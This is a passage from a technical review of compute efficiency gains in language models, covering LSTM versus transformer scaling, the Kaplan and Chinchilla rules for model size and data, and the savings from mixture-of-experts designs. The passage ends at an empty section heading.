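The largest LSTM run used around 10¹⁷ FLOPs. In its review, Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates its curves by about five orders of magnitude, and adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. If the 352× figure holds the transformer's budget fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the matching LSTM would need 352 times that, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The extrapolation would then span more than seven orders of magnitude.

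Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain from all innovations, 3,360×, depends on the slope by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they fixed the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to its measured value and changed only the slope beyond that point, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and kept A fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second range is less informative because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured points. The assumed irreducible loss had much less effect on the total.

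A 25% change in the gap corresponds to a change of only about 0.0065 in the exponent. The fit's statistical error is smaller, at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter of points around the curve. It does not include error from a badly configured LSTM, and there are several reasons to suspect that a better-configured one would have had a steeper slope.

Gundlach and colleagues kept the LSTM at one layer while their transformers became deeper as they became wider. They cite Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), which found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. By this rule, a single layer suits the small LSTMs in the experiment but not the large ones in the extrapolation. An LSTM with 7 billion parameters, a plausible size for 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, would have about 24 layers.

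The networks are also so small that the table for turning tokens into numbers takes up a large share of their parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table accounts for 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters are outside the table. So the slopes partly reflect how each design divides a small number of parameters between the table and everything else, and they may be a poor guide to networks with billions of parameters.

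The training settings may also have held the LSTM back. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, covered only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTM had little chance to learn to retain information for longer. The learning-rate tests also stopped at a width of 256, while the LSTMs went up to 384. The widest LSTMs, which strongly influence the slope, therefore used extrapolated learning rates.

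The short passages, however, favor the LSTM, since attention is most useful over long stretches of text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and that more tuning could improve the LSTM's scaling slope. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs.

### Whether architecture changes the exponent

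Droppo and Elibol provide the closest independent comparison, though with speech instead of text. They trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. As in the text experiment, the LSTM had the shallower slope, with an exponent of 0.167 compared with the transformer's 0.197. The LSTM was better at small sizes, and the transformer would overtake it only as both grew.

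Droppo and Elibol's gap is smaller in relative terms. Their exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, compared with 1.9 for text. Over five orders of magnitude, the gain would grow 6-fold for speech and 25-fold for text. Speech and text may simply differ, but Droppo and Elibol also used LSTMs with several layers, normalization and shortcuts between layers, which may have helped the LSTMs scale.

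Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) provide the usual evidence on the other side in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained language models on increasingly large parts of a billion-word dataset and found that better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a quite different design, all had exponents within about 1% of 0.0656.

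This does not contradict the transformer result, because all of these language models were recurrent. The exponents also describe how loss falls with more data, which can differ from how it falls with more compute. The best model size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.69 for a two-layer LSTM and 0.78 for a four-layer LSTM, so the four-layer model needed more compute to take advantage of the same additional text.

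A recent theory also suggests that the exponent comes from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much easier the next token becomes to guess as the preceding passage gets longer. Their predictions closely match experiments with two styles of transformer. The researchers did not test LSTMs, and a network that makes poor use of distant text might well fall short of the predicted exponent.

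Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, argue that design can change the slope of the scaling curve. The largest changes came from making a transformer deeper while it trains. One such 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of language tests with roughly 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so newer data and training methods may account for part of the difference. Their scaling fits are better evidence, and they show savings that grow with the compute budget.

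### Modern recurrent networks

Newer recurrent networks also read text through a fixed-size state, but they mostly do not have the same shallow slope. This suggests that a fixed-size state is not enough to cause it.

The largest comparison involves xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. The version tested stores its memory as a grid of numbers instead of a list, and it updates the grid by a simpler rule that chips can apply to a whole passage in parallel. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, ran 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, which is beyond the point to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. (Both are lower than 0.093 partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss.)

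xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested. If the small difference in exponents is real, this lead shrinks by about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, so only a very large budget would reverse it. Some of the lead comes from using passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and the team compared it with a transformer design from 2023.

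Other groups have found similar slopes with other designs:

- Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, trained three alternatives to standard attention, one of them a recurrent network, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All scaled much like a transformer.
- For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), researchers compared a transformer, a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and a mixture with attention in every fourth layer. From 60 million to 760 million parameters, they could not distinguish the exponents statistically. The mixture needed less data by a roughly constant factor.
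- In *Complex KDA* (2026), the lead of recurrent and mixed models over a transformer shrank when small models trained on very large amounts of text. The fitted exponents do not clearly show this decline.

ParaRNN is the most direct test of the older design, because Danieli and colleagues started from the classic LSTM. They trained their simplified version and a transformer on the same data, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

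| Approximate size | Transformer | Adapted LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 |

The LSTM starts behind the transformer and ends ahead of it, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found. The largest LSTM used about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the 6ND formula, a little under half the 2023 budget in their extrapolation. Their curves imply that at that budget, an LSTM needs almost 300 times as much compute as a transformer.

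Four model sizes are too few to establish a steeper slope, and the adapted LSTM's lower perplexity did not always bring better test results. At 2.9 billion parameters, it answered 24% of a set of school science questions correctly, while the transformer answered 31%. Still, the comparison would clearly show a disadvantage of several hundred times.

The adapted LSTM differs greatly from a 2016 network. Danieli and colleagues took a transformer and replaced attention with LSTM cells, but kept most of the rest, including the stack of 24 to 32 layers, the ordinary feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones, and the shortcuts that carry information past them. They also borrowed parts from Mamba, a modern recurrent design. In this architecture, LSTM cells seem to scale about as well as attention.

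So the shallow slope probably comes from the LSTMs of the time, not from recurrence in general. The transformer still saved developers compute, since those LSTMs were what they had before 2017. But much of the saving may have come from the deep stack of layers that the transformer introduced around attention, and the transformer saves little or no compute compared with a modern recurrent network. Researchers could find out which parts made the difference by adding them to an old LSTM one at a time and fitting a new scaling law after each addition.

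## Rebalancing model size and training data

Developers who choose the transformer still have to decide how large to make the model. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling N on a fixed budget means halving D. A model that is too small cannot capture all the patterns in its text, while one that is too large is trained on too little text to make good use of its size.

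OpenAI's GPT-3 is a useful example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β predicts what other ways of spending that compute would have achieved. This table uses corrected constants, explained below:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above E |
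|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.6 trillion | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.186 |
| 53 billion | 990 billion | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.175 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.191 |

The best size is about 53 billion parameters, and even a 20-billion-parameter model would have done slightly better than GPT-3. These small differences in loss correspond to a good deal of compute.

### The 2020 rule

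Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and worked out which size reached the lowest loss at each compute budget. They concluded that model size should grow as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times as much compute would therefore make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so it seemed most efficient to train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

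The team knew that their rule could not hold indefinitely. It increases the data so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below the minimum their other results allowed for that much data. They estimated that this contradiction would arise at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that their scaling laws must break down at or before that point. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that compute.

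### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- They chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. On a chart of loss against size, each budget forms a valley with the best size at the bottom. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
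- They fitted the loss formula to all the final losses and calculated the best split from it, which gave 0.46.

By these estimates, parameters and tokens should grow roughly equally, each about threefold for a tenfold increase in compute. When the team tested both rules at 10²¹ FLOPs, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to their recommended size, reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by the 2020 rule.

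In their largest test, the researchers used the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They estimated that the best model size for that budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

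Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and amount of data. It used a newer optimizer, which lowers the loss by itself, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. Because it was trained on over four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to its lower loss on standard texts than to its results on tests where this overlap matters less.

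The comparison also does not measure how much compute the new split saves, because the two models used about the same amount. Measuring the saving would have required training smaller versions of Chinchilla until one only just matched Gopher. Estimates of the saving rely on the formula instead.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a suitable schedule.

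Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They began with a setup close to the 2020 one and corrected it step by step on two collections of web text. The table shows the exponent for N after each step:

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
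| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values exceed 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88. Their batches, the groups of tokens a network processes between adjustments, were too large for small models, and the researchers corrected for this afterward.

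The last layer of a transformer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 study left out this layer's compute, which was about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. As a result, it greatly underestimated the size and training compute of small models, and overestimated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. This was longer than the ideal training run for small models, so they needed extra tokens to get through it. Once compute budgets were large enough to get past the warmup, the best amount of data grew only slowly, and it seemed best to use almost all additional compute for a larger model.

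Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final setup gave about 0.5 without any learning-rate decay. Decay reduces the loss, but it does not explain the disagreement between the two rules.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The 2020 study excluded embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results over the range of model sizes in that study, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 when they left those parameters out. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

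Both studies find that the 2020 counting method distorted the result, but they disagree about whether the method alone can explain it. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on the other causes because they used about as much compute as the original study and about a thousand times as much as Pearce and Song.

These problems fade as models grow. The last layer becomes a small part of the total, and a fixed warmup becomes a small part of training. The 2020 rule described small models fairly well under that setup, but developers applied it to larger models, where the distortions had nearly vanished.

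### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The study that corrected the 2020 rule contained a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable results from the positions and colors of dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and refitted the formula:

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
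| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

The original fit was poor for two reasons. Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The team also confirmed that its search for the best constants had stopped too early. The early stop made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the stated precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

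At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports another discrepancy in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' dimensions. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20 with either set of counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tested deliberate errors and found that multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the best ratio but kept it nearly constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio drift as budgets grew, much as leaving out the embeddings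 did in 2020.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter still depends on the data. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek found a higher exponent, 0.578, for model size (N) on OpenWebText2 and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

### The cost of following the 2020 rule

The loss formula gives the compute wasted by a bad split. Gundlach and colleagues carried out the calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' printed constants. The best split for a budget C is the one that minimizes

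A/N^α + B/D^β, with D = C/(6N)

Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With this split, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), or 0.154 with the printed constants. The least compute that reaches a loss L is then

C(best) = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

For the 2020 rule, Gundlach and colleagues use

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives the loss a developer following the rule would reach. The compute-equivalent gain from switching to the best split is C divided by the least compute needed to reach that same loss.

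With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, a developer following the 2020 rule would train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 139 billion tokens and reach a reducible loss of 0.344. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the developer could reach the same loss using about 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 1/18 of the compute.

The table shows the same calculation at other budgets. Gundlach and colleagues report the 3.7× figure, and the rest of that column follows from their formula. The last two columns are new calculations.

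| Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters and tokens under the 2020 rule | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants | Gain, corrected constants and smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion, 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.1× |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.85× | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 3.7× | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 139 billion | 18× | 7.8× | 3.9× |
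| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion, 259 billion | 46× | 17× | 7.7× |

The last column reflects how Kaplan and colleagues defined compute in the 2020 paper. Their rule uses the least compute that could reach a given loss, with very small batches. Training at the batch size they recommended takes about twice as much, so a developer should apply the rule to only half the actual compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues applied it to the full budget, which makes the models about 1.7 times as large. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the full budget gives 7.7 billion parameters. Half the budget gives 4.7 billion, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for the 2020 rule.

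The two changes together reduce the gain at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs from 3.7× to 1.5×, which is within the range of 1.25× to 1.6× in the final version of Ho and colleagues' study. On a log scale, a 3.7× gain accounts for 16% of Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360×, while a 1.5× gain accounts for 5%. The total would stay the same because Gundlach and colleagues used the same penalty to adjust their estimate for the transformer, so a smaller penalty would shift credit from the rebalancing to the transformer.

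The formula may understate the waste at the largest budgets. The models in the last two rows would train on only 0.12 and 0.04 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some with losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. They could not explain these results and excluded them from the fit. Nobody knows how well a model with 6.4 trillion parameters would perform after training on so little text.

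### The waste in real models

The same method can be applied to real models such as GPT-3. With the published constants, GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.312, of which 0.061 comes from its limited size and 0.251 from its limited data. The most efficient way to reach that loss is to train a 15-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.06 × 10²³ FLOPs, a third of what GPT-3 used.

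With the corrected constants, GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.191, and a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would match it using 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. The estimate of GPT-3's training compute relative to what it needed therefore falls from 3.0× to 1.6×. The corrected fit accounts for more than half of this drop, since undoing the rounding alone gives 2.4×.

This table applies the calculation to other models from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper:

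| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Waste, printed constants | Waste, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3× | 2.9× |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2× | 1.0× |

The corrected constants are more believable here, partly because they make Chinchilla almost exactly optimal, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods suggest it should be. The figures are still approximate because each developer used different text, and the formula describes only training on DeepMind's.

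GPT-3 was also much smaller than the 2020 rule implied for its budget. Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives 513 billion parameters, and the version with half the budget gives 309 billion. With the printed constants, following Gundlach and colleagues' version exactly would have wasted compute by a factor of 11 instead of 3.

### Why the gain keeps growing

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the split between model size and training data, a one-time change that any developer could adopt immediately. The measured gain from this change depends on the compute budget, rising from nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 46× at 10²⁵. Under the old rule, data grows so slowly that it becomes the bottleneck, and most of each increase in compute goes to parameters that barely lower the loss. At very large budgets, the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

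A developer who already uses the best split between model size and training data gains nothing more from the correction as the budget grows. The number rises only because the old rule would do worse at larger budgets. By 10²⁵ FLOPs, the comparison is with a model nobody would build, at a budget where Kaplan and colleagues expected their rule to have failed. Developers could have found the problem without any new invention, by training two models of different sizes with the same compute and comparing them.

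If budgets grow 4.1× a year, the gain in the printed-constants column rises by about 80% a year between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake this kind of growth for a steady flow of new discoveries.

It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 rule. Porian and colleagues say that it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But most of the large models in Hoffmann and colleagues' list used about 300 billion tokens whatever their size, so their developers seem more likely to have copied GPT-3 than to have used a formula. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule, if any, the developer used, so their 3.7× figure assumes a policy that developers may not have followed. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that many developers now deliberately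 train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which may have made the actual saving smaller still.

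## Mixture-of-experts

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so a larger model costs more to train on the same text. A mixture-of-experts model stores many parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so developers can enlarge it with almost no increase in compute per token. Estimates of the saving range from less than 2× to more than 40×, and much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons hold different things fixed.

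### How routing works

Each layer of a transformer has, besides attention, a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. These feed-forward networks contain most of the parameters and take most of the compute. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most or all of them with sets of parallel networks called experts, and adds a router that picks which experts process each token.

The router is usually a single table of numbers. Multiplying it by the list of numbers that represents the token gives one score per expert. The layer then runs only the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

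output = p₁·f₁(x) + … + p_K·f_K(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, f₁ to f_K are the chosen experts, and the weights p come from the scores. The model does not run the other experts for that token.

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) found that models with even a crude router outperformed dense models that used the same amount of compute. The router ignores the surrounding text. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose an expert. Learned routers did better, but they can send most tokens to a few experts, so most designs add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective.

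### Activation ratio and granularity

In Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, a router chooses 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Greater Leverage*). The activation ratio, the fraction of experts in use, is therefore 13/385, or 3.4%. The active share of all parameters is higher, 4.9% (0.85 billion of 17.5 billion), because attention and a few other parts always run. By the 6ND formula, with N counting only active parameters, training on a trillion tokens takes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A dense model with 17.5 billion parameters would need about 20 times as many.

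Granularity describes how finely a designer has divided the experts. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, define it as

G = (width of an ordinary feed-forward network) / (width of one expert)

At a granularity of 2, each expert is split into two half-size ones and the router picks twice as many. The stored and active parameters stay the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from. For example, picking 1 expert from 64 allows 64 choices, while splitting each expert into eight and picking 8 from 512 allows about 10¹⁷. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) extends tests of this idea to models with up to 56 billion total parameters.

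Tian and colleagues use a different formula, so their granularity of 12 corresponds to 24 on Krajewski and colleagues' scale.

### Estimates from 2× to 40×

Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of 2× for mixture-of-experts models from earlier work, without training such models themselves, and applied it at every compute budget. Their appendix treats 2× as an upper limit, and the evidence behind it is mixed. One source, by Riquelme and colleagues on image recognition, reports slightly less than 2×. Another reports larger gains but does not compare models at equal compute.

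Clark and colleagues had more systematic data, from 168 models in six sizes with up to 512 experts. Routing lowered the loss at every size. However, the benefit shrank as models grew, which they described with a formula of this kind:

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

In this formula, N is the number of parameters each token uses and E is the number of experts. The c term weakens the effect of extra experts as N increases. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the formula implied that dense models would be better above about a trillion parameters.

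This result has the same weakness as the work that led developers to make GPT-3 too large. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. This left the larger models short of data, especially the mixture-of-experts models, because each expert learns from only part of the text. If 512 experts were used evenly, with one active per token, each would process about 250 million tokens.

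Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text, from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens, in more than 100 runs. They fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N now counts all the parameters outside the token tables, including inactive experts. The experts in each layer together held 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward network. The data exponent β came out at 0.147, compared with 0.127 for dense models, so mixture-of-experts gained more from additional text. When they let each design use its best split between size and data, the advantage grew with compute instead of shrinking. They calculated a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOPs and more than 40× above 10²⁵.

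The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The largest mixture-of-experts runs had 3.7 billion total parameters and used less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the 40× figure is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. The fitted irreducible loss is only 0.47, far below the usual values of about 1.7 to 2.0. Differences in text and tokens may explain some of that gap, but a curve that flattens too late gives unreliable predictions for very large budgets. The printed constants give a gain of about 19× at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs but only about 28× at 5 × 10²⁵.

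### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues provide the most thorough measurement of the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, which they call "efficiency leverage". They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure it.

The researchers first found good training settings for each design, using budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models worked best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, because only some of the tokens in a batch update any one expert. They also needed more text, with the fitted formulas giving an optimum at 10²² FLOPs of about 320 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for a dense model.

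The team then changed one feature of the design at a time:

- They held the compute per token fixed and increased the number of experts. Loss fell all the way down to the lowest activation ratio tested, 0.8%, at every budget.
- They divided the experts more finely. Loss fell until granularity reached about 12, then rose again.
- They replaced some routed experts with shared ones. A small shared portion was best, and for large runs they recommend a single shared expert.

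The first two results and the effect of the budget went into one formula. With the fitted constants filled in and a negligible term left out, it is

gain = (A + 0.016)^(−s)

s = 0.0761·log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117·log₂G − 0.0167·(log₂G)²

where A is the activation ratio, G the granularity and C the training compute. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²² FLOPs, s is 0.649 and the gain is 7.2×. This table applies the formula to other cases, all with a granularity of 12:

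| Training compute | Gain, 20% of experts active | Gain, 3.1% active | Gain, 0.8% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.7× | 2.9× | 3.6× |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 2.1× | 4.6× | 6.3× |
| 10²² FLOPs | 2.7× | 7.2× | 11× |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 3.4× | 12× | 20× |

The bottom two rows are beyond the range of the runs used to derive the formula, so the team tested the formula's prediction for 10²² FLOPs by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used 7.2 times as much compute per token. It learned faster early on, but Ling-mini-beta caught up, and their final losses differed by about 0.01. Across a broad set of tests, Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Individual results varied widely, with Ling-mini-beta leading by 16 points on one programming test and trailing by 12 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning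 tasks.

The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower final loss. According to its introduction, it was Ling-mini-beta, but in the detailed results Ling-mini-beta only nearly matches the dense model. The difference matters a little because loss falls slowly as models grow. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model with about 5.3 billion parameters would have finished with a loss only 0.01 higher than the 6.1-billion-parameter one. If Ling-mini-beta's loss was also 0.01 higher, the gain was about 6× instead of 7×. Either way, this is much stronger evidence than the extrapolations for LSTMs, because the team trained both models at the scale in question.

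### Why the two large studies differ

Tian and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their results and those of Krajewski and colleagues to sparsity, since the earlier models activated 1/64 of their experts and their own baseline activated 1/32. Their formula suggests that sparsity explains only a small part of the gap. With an activation ratio of 1/64 and equally fine experts, it gives a gain of 5× to 6× at around 10²⁰ FLOPs, far below 20×.

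Tuning is a more likely cause of the difference. Tian and colleagues, who adjusted their training settings for each compute budget, report that Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. A poorly tuned dense baseline would have inflated the gain that Krajewski and colleagues measured. The two teams also extrapolated from different formulas. For these reasons, 7× is the more believable figure at 10²² FLOPs.

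Both studies nevertheless found a gain that grows with scale, and Forethought cites them in arguing that Gundlach and colleagues should not have treated it as constant. The growth is fairly slow. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain at an activation ratio of 3.1% rises by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a scaling exponent about 10% larger than a dense transformer's. By comparison, the modern transformer's exponent was 39% larger than the LSTM's in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Extra experts may also lower the loss without making the curve much steeper, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when they mainly change the constants instead of the exponents.

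A gain of 2× is still reasonable for some models. Tian and colleagues' formula gives 2.3× at 10²² FLOPs for a design with 20% of its experts active and a granularity of 2. Gundlach and colleagues' account stops in 2023, and full-size experts were common when Krajewski and colleagues wrote in early 2024. For newer designs with many small experts, 2× is too low, and a higher figure would change every other innovation's share of the total.

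### Holding total parameters equal

A 17.5-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than a 6.1-billion-parameter one, even if it takes less compute to train. Inactive experts still occupy memory, during training and when the model serves users. A developer with limited memory might therefore ask whether a mixture-of-experts model can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Intuitively, the dense model should perform better, since it uses all its parameters on every token.

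Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense models with equal total parameters and training compute. They tested nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion. A mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token, so it could train on more text with the same total compute. At both sizes, the best models used about 20% of their parameters for each token.

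At 2 billion parameters, the best mixture-of-experts model had a lower loss than a dense model trained with the same compute, and a slightly higher loss than one trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute efficiency gain of about 1.4×. The result was better at 7 billion parameters, where the mixture-of-experts model scored higher than a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute on 12 of 16 tests.

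The 20% optimum is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that activating a smaller share of the experts is always better. They added experts while keeping the active part of the model the same size, so the total grew. When the total is fixed, activating a smaller share shrinks the network that processes each token, and below some point the extra training text no longer makes up for the smaller network.

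Gundlach and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their 2× limit, but the experiment limited the number of parameters, whereas a compute-equivalent gain counts FLOPs and places no limit on memory. A developer free to add parameters could do better than Li and colleagues' models did, so their result is closer to a minimum gain than a maximum.

The 2-billion-parameter model also needed 4.6 times as much text as the dense model. When Li and colleagues repeated a smaller set of text instead, the loss rose only slightly and remained below the dense model's. Some test results worsened more. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a four-choice test, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

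### What limits further sparsity

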